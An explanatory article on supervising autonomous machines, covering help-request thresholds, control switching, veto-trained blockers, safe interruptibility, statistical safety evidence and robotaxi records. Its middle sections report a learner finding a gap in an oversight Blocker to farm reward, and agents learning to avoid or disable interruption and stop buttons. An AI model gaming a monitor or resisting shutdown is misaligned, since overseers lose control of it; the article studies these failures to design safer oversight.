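| 10% | 52 | 36 | 4 | £252 |
| 2% | 127 | 108 | 1 | £177 |
| 0.5% | 227 | 207 | 0 | £227 |

The 2% threshold is cheapest, although 108 of its 127 calls are needless. This assumes that the robot's estimates are accurate and that the farmer prevents every mistake the robot calls her about. After a hundred false alarms, she may start pressing "continue" without looking. If she does so one time in three, the cost at 2% rises to about £494, and a 10% threshold would be better as long as fewer calls kept her attentive.

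If a mistake could kill someone, the threshold falls almost to zero, so the robot would ask constantly. It should slow down or stop by itself while it waits for an answer.

### Calibrated questions

The threshold is only as reliable as the robot's estimates, and learned models are often confident when they are wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with KnowNo, a system in which a large language model plans a robot's next step. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. The model lists four possible steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a confidence score.

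Beforehand, the researchers collect scenarios with known right answers, 400 in their experiments. For each scenario, they subtract the model's confidence in the right answer from 1. To be right at least 85% of the time, the basic method takes the 341st smallest of these 400 values, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. If that value is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the model's confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, the robot keeps both options and asks for help. If the confidences are 0.9 and 0.05, it keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead.

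The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly skewed, although the robot may then ask more often. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than other methods.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. New situations must come from the same mixture as the calibration scenarios, so a robot calibrated on small weeds in May has no guarantee among tall ones in July. The human must choose correctly when asked, and the robot must carry out the step properly. The 85% is also an average, so the robot could be right in nearly all the easy cases and only half of the hard ones.

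Another AI model can answer some of the machine's questions instead of a person. In *FastHarness* (2026), a stronger AI model reviews the work of a robot's policy. The system decides how often to review each recurring stage of a task based on the results of earlier reviews.

### The cost of switching

Changing who is in control burdens the human, who has to stop what they are doing and catch up. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes this burden in a switching rule, along with the human's override propensity, p, the probability that the human takes over when the machine hasn't asked.

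Let D be the amount by which human control would make the rest of the task cheaper. Taking over costs the human h, and making a request costs the machine a. While the machine is in control, there are three main options, with costs measured against having the human in control already:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | D |
| Rely on the human to override unasked | h + (1 − p)D |
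| Have the machine ask, and the human take over | h + a |

Relying on an override is cheaper than leaving the machine in control if D is above h/p, and cheaper than a request if D is below a/(1 − p). Both can be true only if

p ≥ h/(h + a)

In Banik and Hovakimyan's example, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.6. If p is 0.7, relying on an unasked override is the best option when D is between about 0.43 and 0.67, and the machine should ask when D is larger. If p is 0.3, relying on an override is never the best option, and the machine should ask once D exceeds 0.5. A machine with an inattentive supervisor therefore has to ask more often.

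The rule assumes that the human and the machine have the same objective, that the costs are known, and that each steers in a fixed, mathematically simple way. Banik and Hovakimyan tested it on a simulated drone with a simulated human. The rule's total cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 for constant human control and 45.6 for constant machine control. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%. A cruder rule, which called the human whenever the drone was too far from its target state, had the highest cost, 55.3. Each run represents only three seconds of flight, about as long as an average driver needs to take over, so the test leaves out much of what makes real handovers difficult.

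In practice someone also has to estimate p. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest counting how often the human overrides the machine when it is in control and hasn't asked for help. But a low count can mean either that the human is inattentive or that the machine seldom needs correcting, and these call for opposite responses.

Failures that come in clusters raise a further problem, which is how long the human should keep control. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, study this in AI agents that write software, where one error can mislead the agent's later steps. In their model, every incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents:

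incident rate = baseline rate + the fading effects of all past incidents

In records of real coding agents, models with this kind of memory predicted later incidents better than models without it. Yan and colleagues then trained a policy in simulation to choose when the human should take over, how much to check, and when to let the AI work alone again. A recent cluster of incidents can justify more checking even after the work looks good again, and handing back control becomes reasonable after a quiet period.

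How much of the time the human was in charge depended heavily on how strongly each incident affected later ones. In runs that began with the AI in control, the human was in charge 46% of the time in the standard case, 0.9% when each incident had half the usual effect on later ones, and 74% when it had one and a half times the usual effect.

The model assumes that the human notices incidents promptly and that checking makes one incident less likely to cause another. It also assumes that a switch takes a random amount of time, so it doesn't cover emergency stops. Its logic applies only partly to physical machines. A hoeing robot with mud on its lens will make several mistakes in a row, and the farmer would be right to keep control after the second. But the mud causes all of these mistakes, so closer checking won't make them less frequent unless she also cleans the lens.

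### Training a substitute for the human

A model can learn which actions to block from a person who vetoes dangerous ones. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this in *Trial without Error* (2017) with software learning to play three Atari games. For about the first four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game, replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one, and penalized the software for it. A second model, the Blocker, learned to imitate these vetoes and then replaced the person.

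The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight from the human and then the Blocker, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and its death rate in Road Runner fell by a factor of 50.

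Road Runner was harder because the learner could gain by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, where points were easier to earn. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the learner's search for reward led it to a gap in the Blocker. It could wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it, which the Blocker failed to recognise as dangerous. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human's labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of what it had been.

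Penalties alone did not stop a Pong learner from causing occasional catastrophes, because it periodically forgot how bad they were. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently.

The method also becomes more expensive as the learner improves. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human's time as

time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. A learner that already avoided catastrophes would attempt one only about once in 100,000 decisions, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. Collecting vetoes takes the least time when a machine is still bad at its job, but a physical machine that bad should not be near people, so its trainer would have to use a simulator or staged hazards, like the farmer's straw dummies.

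### Interruptions that bias learning

A machine that learns from rewards can also learn from being stopped, and it may learn something its operator didn't intend. Suppose the hoeing robot earns 10 points for finishing a row beside the road and 6 for a row in the middle of the field. Half the time, the farmer stops it beside the road because walkers are passing, and it earns nothing. A roadside row therefore earns 5 points on average, so the robot comes to prefer the middle of the field, although she never meant to discourage it from hoeing by the road. If it could affect whether she stops it, it might learn to do that too.

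Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong described this problem in 2016. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their solution. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would earn the most reward if nobody ever interrupted it again. Q-learning, a common method, meets this definition if it explores enough. It values an action by the best the learner could do next, not by what the human then makes it do. The robot would therefore still value a roadside row at 10.

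Orseau and Armstrong let interruptions take effect only some of the time at first, with a probability that rises towards 1, so that the learner explores enough. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a hoe whose stop button works only some of the time is unsafe to stand near. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building shutdown mechanisms that operate outside an AI agent's own reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. A physical switch that cuts the robot's power meets that standard, provided stopping is safe, but what the robot learns from being switched off is a separate question.

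Another option is never to interrupt the machine while it is learning. In a simulation in *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent that nobody had interrupted during training never disabled its stop button, even when a human later pressed it 50 times and cut the agent's reward from 9,967 to 5,655. The agent had never learned that the button could reduce its reward. This is little help to the farmer, because her robot is supposed to keep learning from her interventions.

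She needs the robot to learn from her corrections but not from her interruptions. Some methods can't tell the two apart. Lin and colleagues describe one, called RLIF, that counts the start of any intervention as a penalty, so stopping the robot to have lunch would teach it that it had done something wrong. A second button would help. One would mean "that was a mistake" and the other "stop for now", and the software would learn only from the first.

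### Why fewer interventions can mean more missed failures

As a robot learns, its operator usually intervenes less, but, as with test cars, the count also falls when the supervisor stops paying attention. In this invented example, the robot improves a little and the farmer's attention declines a lot:

| Per 100 hours | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that need correcting | 20 | 15 |
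| Share she corrects | 90% | 40% |
| Interventions | 18 | 6 |
| Failures she misses | 2 | 9 |

Interventions fall by two-thirds while missed failures more than quadruple. The supervisor may be looking at her phone, even if she has a clean record, as the safety driver in Tempe did. Or she may now accept a few damaged plants that she would once have saved.

When the robot decides when to ask for help, the number of requests can mislead in the same way. Hoque and colleagues tested a version of their system that asked only about risky situations and not about novel ones. It averaged 0.33 requests per successful attempt, against 1.35 for the full system, but it succeeded in only 12 of 20 attempts, while the full system succeeded in all 20.

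A machine that learns from corrections can even pick up its supervisor's complacency. In Kelly and colleagues' method, a human who starts stepping in later does so when the machine's doubt is higher. This raises the doubt threshold, so the machine classes more dangerous positions as safe. A model trained on vetoes has the same weakness, because each dangerous action the human allows becomes an example of a safe one.

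The farmer can check for this in the robot's recordings. Suppose they contain 1,000 ten-minute stretches without an intervention. She picks 50 at random and watches them carefully, and in two of them she finds a failure she had missed. Her best estimate is that 40 of the 1,000 contain a missed failure, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 140. Even a rough estimate is useful, because the intervention count leaves out the failures she missed. She can also add the ones she finds to the robot's training data.

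## Evidence needed before supervision is reduced

A manufacturer sells 50 tractors that detect obstacles and stop for them. The owners supervise the tractors for a season, and none of them hits anything. The owners would now like to do other work while the tractors drive. A season without collisions is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of safety than most people would expect, because even a machine that has mishaps fairly often can get through a short test without one.

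### The 3/n rule

Suppose mishaps happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of having none in n hours is

e^(−λn)

This chance falls to 5% when λn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So if the true rate were above

λ = 3/n

a clean run of n hours would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians say that such a run supports a rate below 3/n at 95% confidence. They don't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, since that also depends on what else one knows about the machine.

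If the owners will accept one mishap per 10,000 hours, they need about 30,000 hours without a mishap. Fifty tractors working 600 hours each can log that in one season, but a farmer relying on her own tractor would need 50 years. The same calculation applies to trials, so a trainee has to stop for about 150 dummies in a row to show that he misses no more than one in 50.

Good machines can easily fail this test. Tractors that exactly met the target would have only a 5% chance of a season without a mishap, and even tractors ten times as safe would have a mishap in about one season in four. After one mishap, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so the fleet would need about 47,000 hours to support the same claim.

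### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

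Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

The software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation at all, and 100,000 cars is already mass operation. Jones's fleet would cover 275 million miles in about five months, and would kill about 30 people over that distance if its cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers. A large fleet produces evidence sooner, but it also exposes more people to the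 machine before anyone knows how safe it is.

### Adding what was known beforehand

The 3/n rule uses no prior knowledge about the machine. But a developer who has spent years checking a car's brakes and software has some reason to trust it before it drives a mile. Bayesian inference accounts for this by starting with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible mishap rate, and updating those probabilities as evidence comes in.

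Nobody can justify a complete prior. An engineer may have good grounds for being 90% sure that the mishap rate is below some target, but not for saying how the remaining 10% is spread over worse rates. When there are few or no mishaps to learn from, the answer depends heavily on that spread. To avoid guessing it, an assessor using conservative Bayesian inference states only the beliefs they can defend, then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer.

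Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to Kalra and Paddock's question. They supposed that a developer is 90% sure that its car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver. In the worst case, the car only just meets that goal if the developer is right, and is only just worse than a human driver if the developer is wrong. A much more dangerous car would probably have revealed itself early, so clean miles would soon rule it out. The miles needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are then

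n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (r − g)

θ is the prior confidence that the car meets the goal, g is the goal and r is the human rate, both in deaths per mile. The 19 appears because 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The developer starts with odds of 9 to 1, so driving without a death has to multiply them by only about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. If the developer were only 10% sure, the odds would have to grow 171-fold, which would take 476 million miles.

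By the same formula, if the tractor owners can justify 90% confidence that the tractors have less than one mishap per million hours, they need about 7,500 hours without a mishap instead of 30,000.

Most of the reduction in test miles comes from the prior, so it has to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on a safety system simple enough to verify by conventional methods, such as one that only brings the car to a stop, and partly on how often similar claims about similar systems turned out to be true. If the developer picks 90% because it sounds reasonable, the 69 million miles don't show that the car meets the safety goal. Driving without incident also can't show that the car is safer than the goal, because the developer has stated no belief about rates below it.

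The most pessimistic prior for one question, such as whether the rate is below a limit, can be too optimistic for another, such as what the average risk is. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn against reusing a worst-case prior without working it out again for the new question.

### Doubt about the safety claim itself

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show why even a very strong safety claim says little about a machine's first weeks. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that an aircraft's chance of an accident is at most one in a billion per flight, and certain that it is no worse than one in a thousand. The highest average risk consistent with these beliefs is

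0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the claimed risk. Almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Improving the claim to one in ten billion would make practically no difference, while halving the doubt would halve the risk.

Operating without accidents reduces this doubt, but slowly. In another example, someone is 80% sure that the risk is at most one in 100,000 per mission. It takes about 1,000 accident-free missions before the worst-case average risk falls to one in 10,000. It is therefore sensible to start with few machines and add more as the doubt shrinks.

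### Confidence bootstrapping

Many developers already expand a fleet by instinct as it builds a record of safe operation. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out how quickly a fleet can grow without exceeding an agreed risk. They calculate how much longer the machine can operate before the chance of a mishap becomes too high, and call this the confidence horizon. They don't try to prove that the machine is safe for life.

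Their model divides operation into equal units, such as trips or kilometres, each with the same independent chance of a mishap. With probability P, the machine has no dangerous design fault and will never cause a mishap. Otherwise it has an unknown chance q of causing one in each unit. After T clean units, the probability of another F clean units is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T+F)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

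The assessor has to defend a value for P but not for q. For q they take whatever value makes the result worst.

Suppose a mine runs a fixed number of driverless trucks for a year without a mishap. Its engineers were 92% sure beforehand that the trucks had no dangerous fault, and the mine accepts a 5% risk of a mishap. The worst case is a fault that had about a 30% chance of causing a mishap during that first year, because a more frequent fault would probably have shown up already and a rarer one would probably stay hidden for years. After the clean year, the probability that the trucks have this fault falls from 8% to about 5.7%. Over the next five years the fault would have an 83% chance of causing a mishap, so the overall risk is 0.057 × 0.83, or just under 5%. The mine therefore has a confidence horizon of five years, the period over which the risk stays within its limit.

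The horizon is a fixed multiple, k, of past clean operation, and here k = 5. Two clean months would justify the remaining ten months of a one-year pilot, and five clean years would justify the remaining 25 years of a 30-year working life.

A growing fleet uses up the horizon faster, because the horizon is an amount of operation and more trucks get through it in fewer months. If new trucks arrive at a steady rate, the total operation grows with the square of time. For the total to become k + 1 times as large, the elapsed time has to become only √(k + 1) times as long, so after t clean years the horizon is

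(√(k + 1) − 1) × t

For k = 5 this is about 1.45 years after one clean year, however fast the trucks arrive, provided the rate stays constant. The horizon is also very sensitive to the prior confidence. These figures, from the calculations by Bishop and colleagues, assume one clean year and an accepted risk of 5%:

| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Horizon with a fixed fleet | Horizon with a steadily growing fleet |
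|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10 years | 2.3 years |
| 92% | 5 years | 1.45 years |
| 90% | 3 years | 1 year |
| 82% | 1 year | 5 months |
| 50% | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |

In one example, five vehicles built for a restricted site run for two years without a mishap. Those 120 vehicle-months justify 600 more. If the fleet stayed at five, the horizon, meaning the time before the risk exceeds the limit, would be ten years. Once the factory starts delivering ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about ten months. If it delivers only three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. The slower start gives managers about five more months to notice a problem.

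### What can break the calculation

The calculation can't justify the pilot, because the worst-case risk before the trucks have done any work is 8%, which is more than the mine accepts. The mine either needs other evidence to justify the pilot or has to run it where a mishap would do little harm.

It also depends on a real chance that the machine has no dangerous fault. That may be plausible for a truck on a closed site with a simple, well-verified system that stops it for obstacles. Bishop and colleagues don't think it plausible for a car that relies on machine learning in city traffic. For such cars they replace "no fault" with "a very low mishap rate". This works only while the fleet has driven so little that the low rate adds almost nothing to the risk. In their example, a developer is 80% sure that its cars have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and accepts a 10% risk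 of a mishap. It can run one test car for a month, then three, then nine. The risk added by the low rate stays negligible for about the first 100 car-months.

An argument for reducing supervision that relies on the machine having no faults fails after a single mishap, because the mishap proves that there is a fault. Rejecting the argument for that reason is reasonable early on, when an acceptably safe machine should have no mishaps. The same test is no use for a mass-market car, which will eventually have some mishaps even if it is much safer than human drivers.

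Finally, future operation has to resemble past operation. A summer without failures is weak evidence of how the machine will perform in winter, and one test car can't cover every region where later cars will drive. The machine's software must also stay the same, which is difficult for a product that receives frequent updates.

### When the software or surroundings change

A developer who keeps all the old evidence after an update is assuming that the update did no harm. Throwing it all away wastes years of testing.

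Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more clean miles a car needs in a new city after driving 69 million in another. If the developer is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs none. If the developer is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million. If the developer is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the first city's total. The same figures apply to a new version of the software in the same city.

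Oddly, a car with a good record in one city needs more testing in a second city than a car with no record. This is because the developer had strong independent grounds for trusting the car in the first city, but trusts it in the second only because the two cities seem alike. In the worst case, the car is exceptionally safe in the first city and not safe enough in the second. Clean miles in the first city do nothing to rule this out, and a very large number of them makes it more likely.

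Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their invented example, difficult situations make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor is also 80% sure that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 situations in each season, and wants to show that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 in summer. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter situations without a failure can replace only about 120 such situations in summer.

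More winter driving would hardly help. With 200 clean summer situations, the winter record raises the assessor's confidence from 84% to 90%, where it levels off. The assessor also has the advantage of reasoning from a harder season to an easier one. The tractor owners have a clean record from dry spring fields and would have to argue that autumn mud and low sun are no harder. They probably can't, so they should keep supervising through their first autumn.

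### Records that hide the kind of failure

Poor records can also make a cautious calculation too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a danger, but many logs record only that it failed, not which kind of failure occurred.

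Distinguishing between kinds of mistake makes no difference until the first failure, after which it can make an enormous difference. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, then one wrong one. An assessor who knows which kind of mistake it was needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain the lost confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who doesn't. With weaker prior knowledge, no number of correct decisions is enough.

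Knowing more about a failure can make the assessor less confident. Suppose the assessor had thought it possible that the monitor practically never misses a danger. If the monitor then misses one, that possibility is gone, and a much less reliable monitor becomes the better explanation. An assessor who knows only that "a failure" occurred can't draw this conclusion. When the kind of failure is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend doing the calculation for every possible combination and using the worst result.

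These effects are so large because the targets are extremely strict and the priors deliberately pessimistic, so the operator of an ordinary fleet shouldn't expect a factor of a thousand. The practical advice is still easy to follow. A farmer who writes "stopped for a shadow" or "didn't stop for a calf" instead of "obstacle fault" has a far more useful record.

### What belongs in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular use. Clean hours are only one part of it. For tractors that will work without a supervisor, the other parts might look like this:

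| Evidence | What the owners need to know | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | What could go wrong, and how badly | It leaves out a hazard that nobody thought of |
| Simulation | Whether the tractor copes with rare situations | The simulated child is easier to detect than a real one |
| Near misses | How often it almost hits something | Nobody notices or reports them |
| Independent checks | Whether people or systems outside the main design agree that it is safe | They share its mistaken assumptions |
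| Detection of its own faults | Whether it stops when a sensor is dirty or broken | The test covers only faults that are easy to stage |

**Hazard analysis** comes first because it determines what the other evidence has to cover. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in road vehicle electronics, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how controllable it is. Controllability usually depends on a driver, so if engineers rated a steering fault as controllable because someone could grab the wheel, they have to rate it again before that person leaves. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from machines that are working as designed.

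Near misses provide evidence sooner than accidents because they are more common. Safety researchers call near misses leading indicators and accidents lagging indicators. But someone has to establish how the two are related. For example, a tractor that often stops late for fence posts may or may not be likely to hit a person.

Companies have published many disengagements, in which a test car's safety driver takes over or the car hands back control, but these are poor evidence of safety. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) used 51 months of data from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, to forecast its disengagements. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. Like other intervention counts, the data include needless takeovers and leave out missed dangers. A falling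 trend also doesn't show whether the latest update has made the car much worse, because too few failures may have occurred since then to affect the forecast. And a company judged by its disengagements has a reason to discourage its drivers from taking over.

**Independent checks** can be part of the machine or part of the assessment. In one common design, the main software proposes an action, a separate checker approves or rejects it, and a fallback system stops the vehicle if necessary. Bishop and colleagues point out that a checker tested once can't be assumed to perform as well in every vehicle, because different main software makes different mistakes. Outside assessors provide the other kind of check. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for two separate lines of argument, one about how well the developer built the system and one based on independent measures such as statistical testing.

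**Detecting its own faults** matters more once the tractor has nobody on board to notice a muddy camera. The owners could cover lenses, unplug sensors and block the satellite signal, then count how often the tractor stops. If it stops 300 times out of 300, the 3/n rule supports a miss rate below 1% for those kinds of fault.

A safety case also has to change as evidence arrives, and under the American standard UL 4600 developers keep updating it with what they learn from actual operation. Fixing the cause of a near miss usually strengthens the case, but Bishop and colleagues warn that repairing a machine-learning system may just replace one fault with another.

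### Waymo's record without a driver

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
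|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo counts crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage data for the same counties, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Because many human crashes are never reported to the police, Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing and adjusts for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo publishes the underlying data, and outside researchers reviewed the basic method for journals.

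The 95% reduction is based on only about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The benefit also varies by crash type. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. It also leaves out motorways, where its cars have driven relatively little, and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed. It doesn't adjust for time of day. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the car is better than a careful driver. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent car models, a somewhat harder comparison.

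The main criticism is that crash statistics leave out other kinds of harm. In March 2026 a driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. There was no crash, so the incident doesn't affect the comparison. Blocked junctions and delayed emergency vehicles need to be counted separately, especially as the fleet grows.

These gaps don't come close to explaining an 82% reduction. The comparison is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people on city streets than human drivers would have. It is weaker evidence about the next version of the software, because it pools all the versions released so far. If a new version drove 5 million miles without a serious crash, the 3/n rule would support only the claim that its rate was below 0.6 per million miles, which is nearly three times the human rate. Showing that it matched the human rate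 would take about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could collect those miles quickly, but only after releasing the software. Waymo says that it approves each release based on its safety case and uses the crash comparison afterwards to check that the process works.

### Why clean supervised hours are not enough

Waymo's miles are direct evidence for driving without a supervisor because nobody was at the wheel. The 50 tractors had their owners on board, so their 30,000 incident-free hours show how safe a tractor and an owner are together, and the owner may be responsible for much of that safety.

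If the owners catch 49 of every 50 dangerous failures, the tractors could head for something 150 times in a season and still meet the target. If nobody were watching, each of those 150 failures could end in a collision.

The owners can improve the evidence by counting the mishaps they prevented. Suppose they stopped the tractors 12 times, and a careful review finds that four of those stops prevented a collision. Without them, the tractors would have had four mishaps in 30,000 hours. The best estimate is one every 7,500 hours, but at 95% confidence the rate could be as high as one every 3,300. The season therefore doesn't support the target of one in 10,000, even though no mishaps occurred.

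Interventions are difficult to review because they change what happens next. If the owner brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. A reviewer has to reconstruct what the tractor would have done without the braking, and perhaps what a startled cow would have done. Salako and Muhammad note that such reconstructions depend on the model used and may not settle the question.

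An owner on board also helps in ways that intervention counts leave out. She wipes the camera, waits for fog to clear and doesn't start the tractor where children are playing. The tractor's record therefore comes from conditions she chose. Before she leaves, either the tractor must be able to detect those conditions reliably or someone else must check them.

The most direct evidence comes from letting the tractor handle obstacles by itself where a mistake would damage only a straw dummy. In a fenced field with no people or animals, the owners could place 300 dummies in different crops and at different times of day, and let the tractor drive without intervening. If it stops for all 300, the 3/n rule supports a miss rate below 1%. With a real obstacle every 200 hours, that would mean less than one collision in 20,000 hours, which is less than half the target rate. The test would also take far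 less time than 30,000 hours of driving without a collision. However, a tractor that stops for an upright straw figure may still fail to detect a calf lying in tall wheat.

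## Removing the on-board supervisor in stages

The tractor owners can reduce their supervision in stages before leaving the tractor to work alone. An owner could first ride along without touching the controls, then stand at the field gate with a remote stop, then work in the next field and look over now and then. Each stage removes some of the owner's help and shows how well the tractor works without it.

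Robotaxi companies follow a similar order, although few go through every stage and some run two at once:

| Stage | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver at the controls | Whether the car can drive the route with help | How the car does alone |
| Observer without full controls, who can perhaps order a stop | Whether stopping is enough help | Situations where stopping is the wrong response |
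| Empty car that staff follow or watch closely | Getting stuck, losing the data link, stopping by itself | Anything that riders do |
| Staff as riders | Pick-ups, doors, calls for help | Riders who are drunk, confused or in a hurry |
| Invited members of the public | Ordinary trips and complaints | Large numbers, and people who misuse the car |
| Open service | Everyday use within the operating domain | New places, seasons and software |

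Risk rises most sharply when the last person who can intervene in time leaves the car. If safety drivers catch nine dangerous failures in ten, the same car will have ten times as many mishaps per mile on its first day without them. The company can keep the expected number of mishaps per day the same by running a tenth as many cars, which is a good reason to start with a handful. But a smaller fleet doesn't make any single ride safer, so the riders and pedestrians who encounter those cars still face the full tenfold increase in risk.

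### Tesla in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in every car, usually in the front passenger seat. A monitor in that seat can order the car to stop but can't easily take the wheel. Tesla began testing cars without monitors in December and started carrying passengers without them in January 2026.

Elon Musk announced robotaxi rides with "no safety monitor in the car". SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* points out that this wording covers only the inside of the car, and riders' videos showed other cars following the robotaxis. Tesla had not explained why. One of the people filming guessed that the other cars were there for validation, according to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*.

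If the people in the second car could stop the robotaxi, Tesla had only moved its supervisors to another car. Supervising would also have been harder from there. The robotaxi blocks much of the view ahead, so a follower may notice a failure only once the robotaxi is visibly doing something wrong.

The unsupervised fleet then seems to have shrunk. The crowdsourced website Robotaxi Tracker had never listed more than eight such cars in Austin, and by March at least four of them had not appeared for 30 days, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* (2026). Jalopnik is openly hostile to Tesla, and volunteers can easily miss a car. A smaller fleet isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a company that finds a problem after removing its monitors ought to run fewer cars. But outsiders couldn't tell whether Tesla had withdrawn the cars for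 safety reasons or they were in for repair.

By August, all 170 Austin rides that the tracker had logged in two weeks were unsupervised, and they involved 54 cars, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). This is decent evidence that on-board monitors had become rare, but it can't show whether anyone was watching remotely. Engadget adds that some earlier rides that looked unsupervised had been connected to remote human drivers.

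On 3 September Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla certified that the car meets all applicable safety standards, and the agency wants to know how far the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable. The inquiry concerns paperwork and test data, and NHTSA has not alleged a defect. Tesla extended Cybercab rides to Dallas in November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Lucid, Uber Edge Closer To Taking On Tesla's Robotaxis* (2026).

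The January announcements that SlashGear and BGR quote contain no safety figures. By the time of the Cybercab launch, TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab hits the road as Robotaxi fleet reaches 'one million miles'* at least gave a distance for unsupervised driving. At the human crash rates Waymo uses for comparison, people would have about four injury crashes in a million miles, and 0.2 serious ones. If Tesla also published its crashes, a million miles could therefore show whether its cars injure people several times as often as human drivers do, but it could show very little about deaths.

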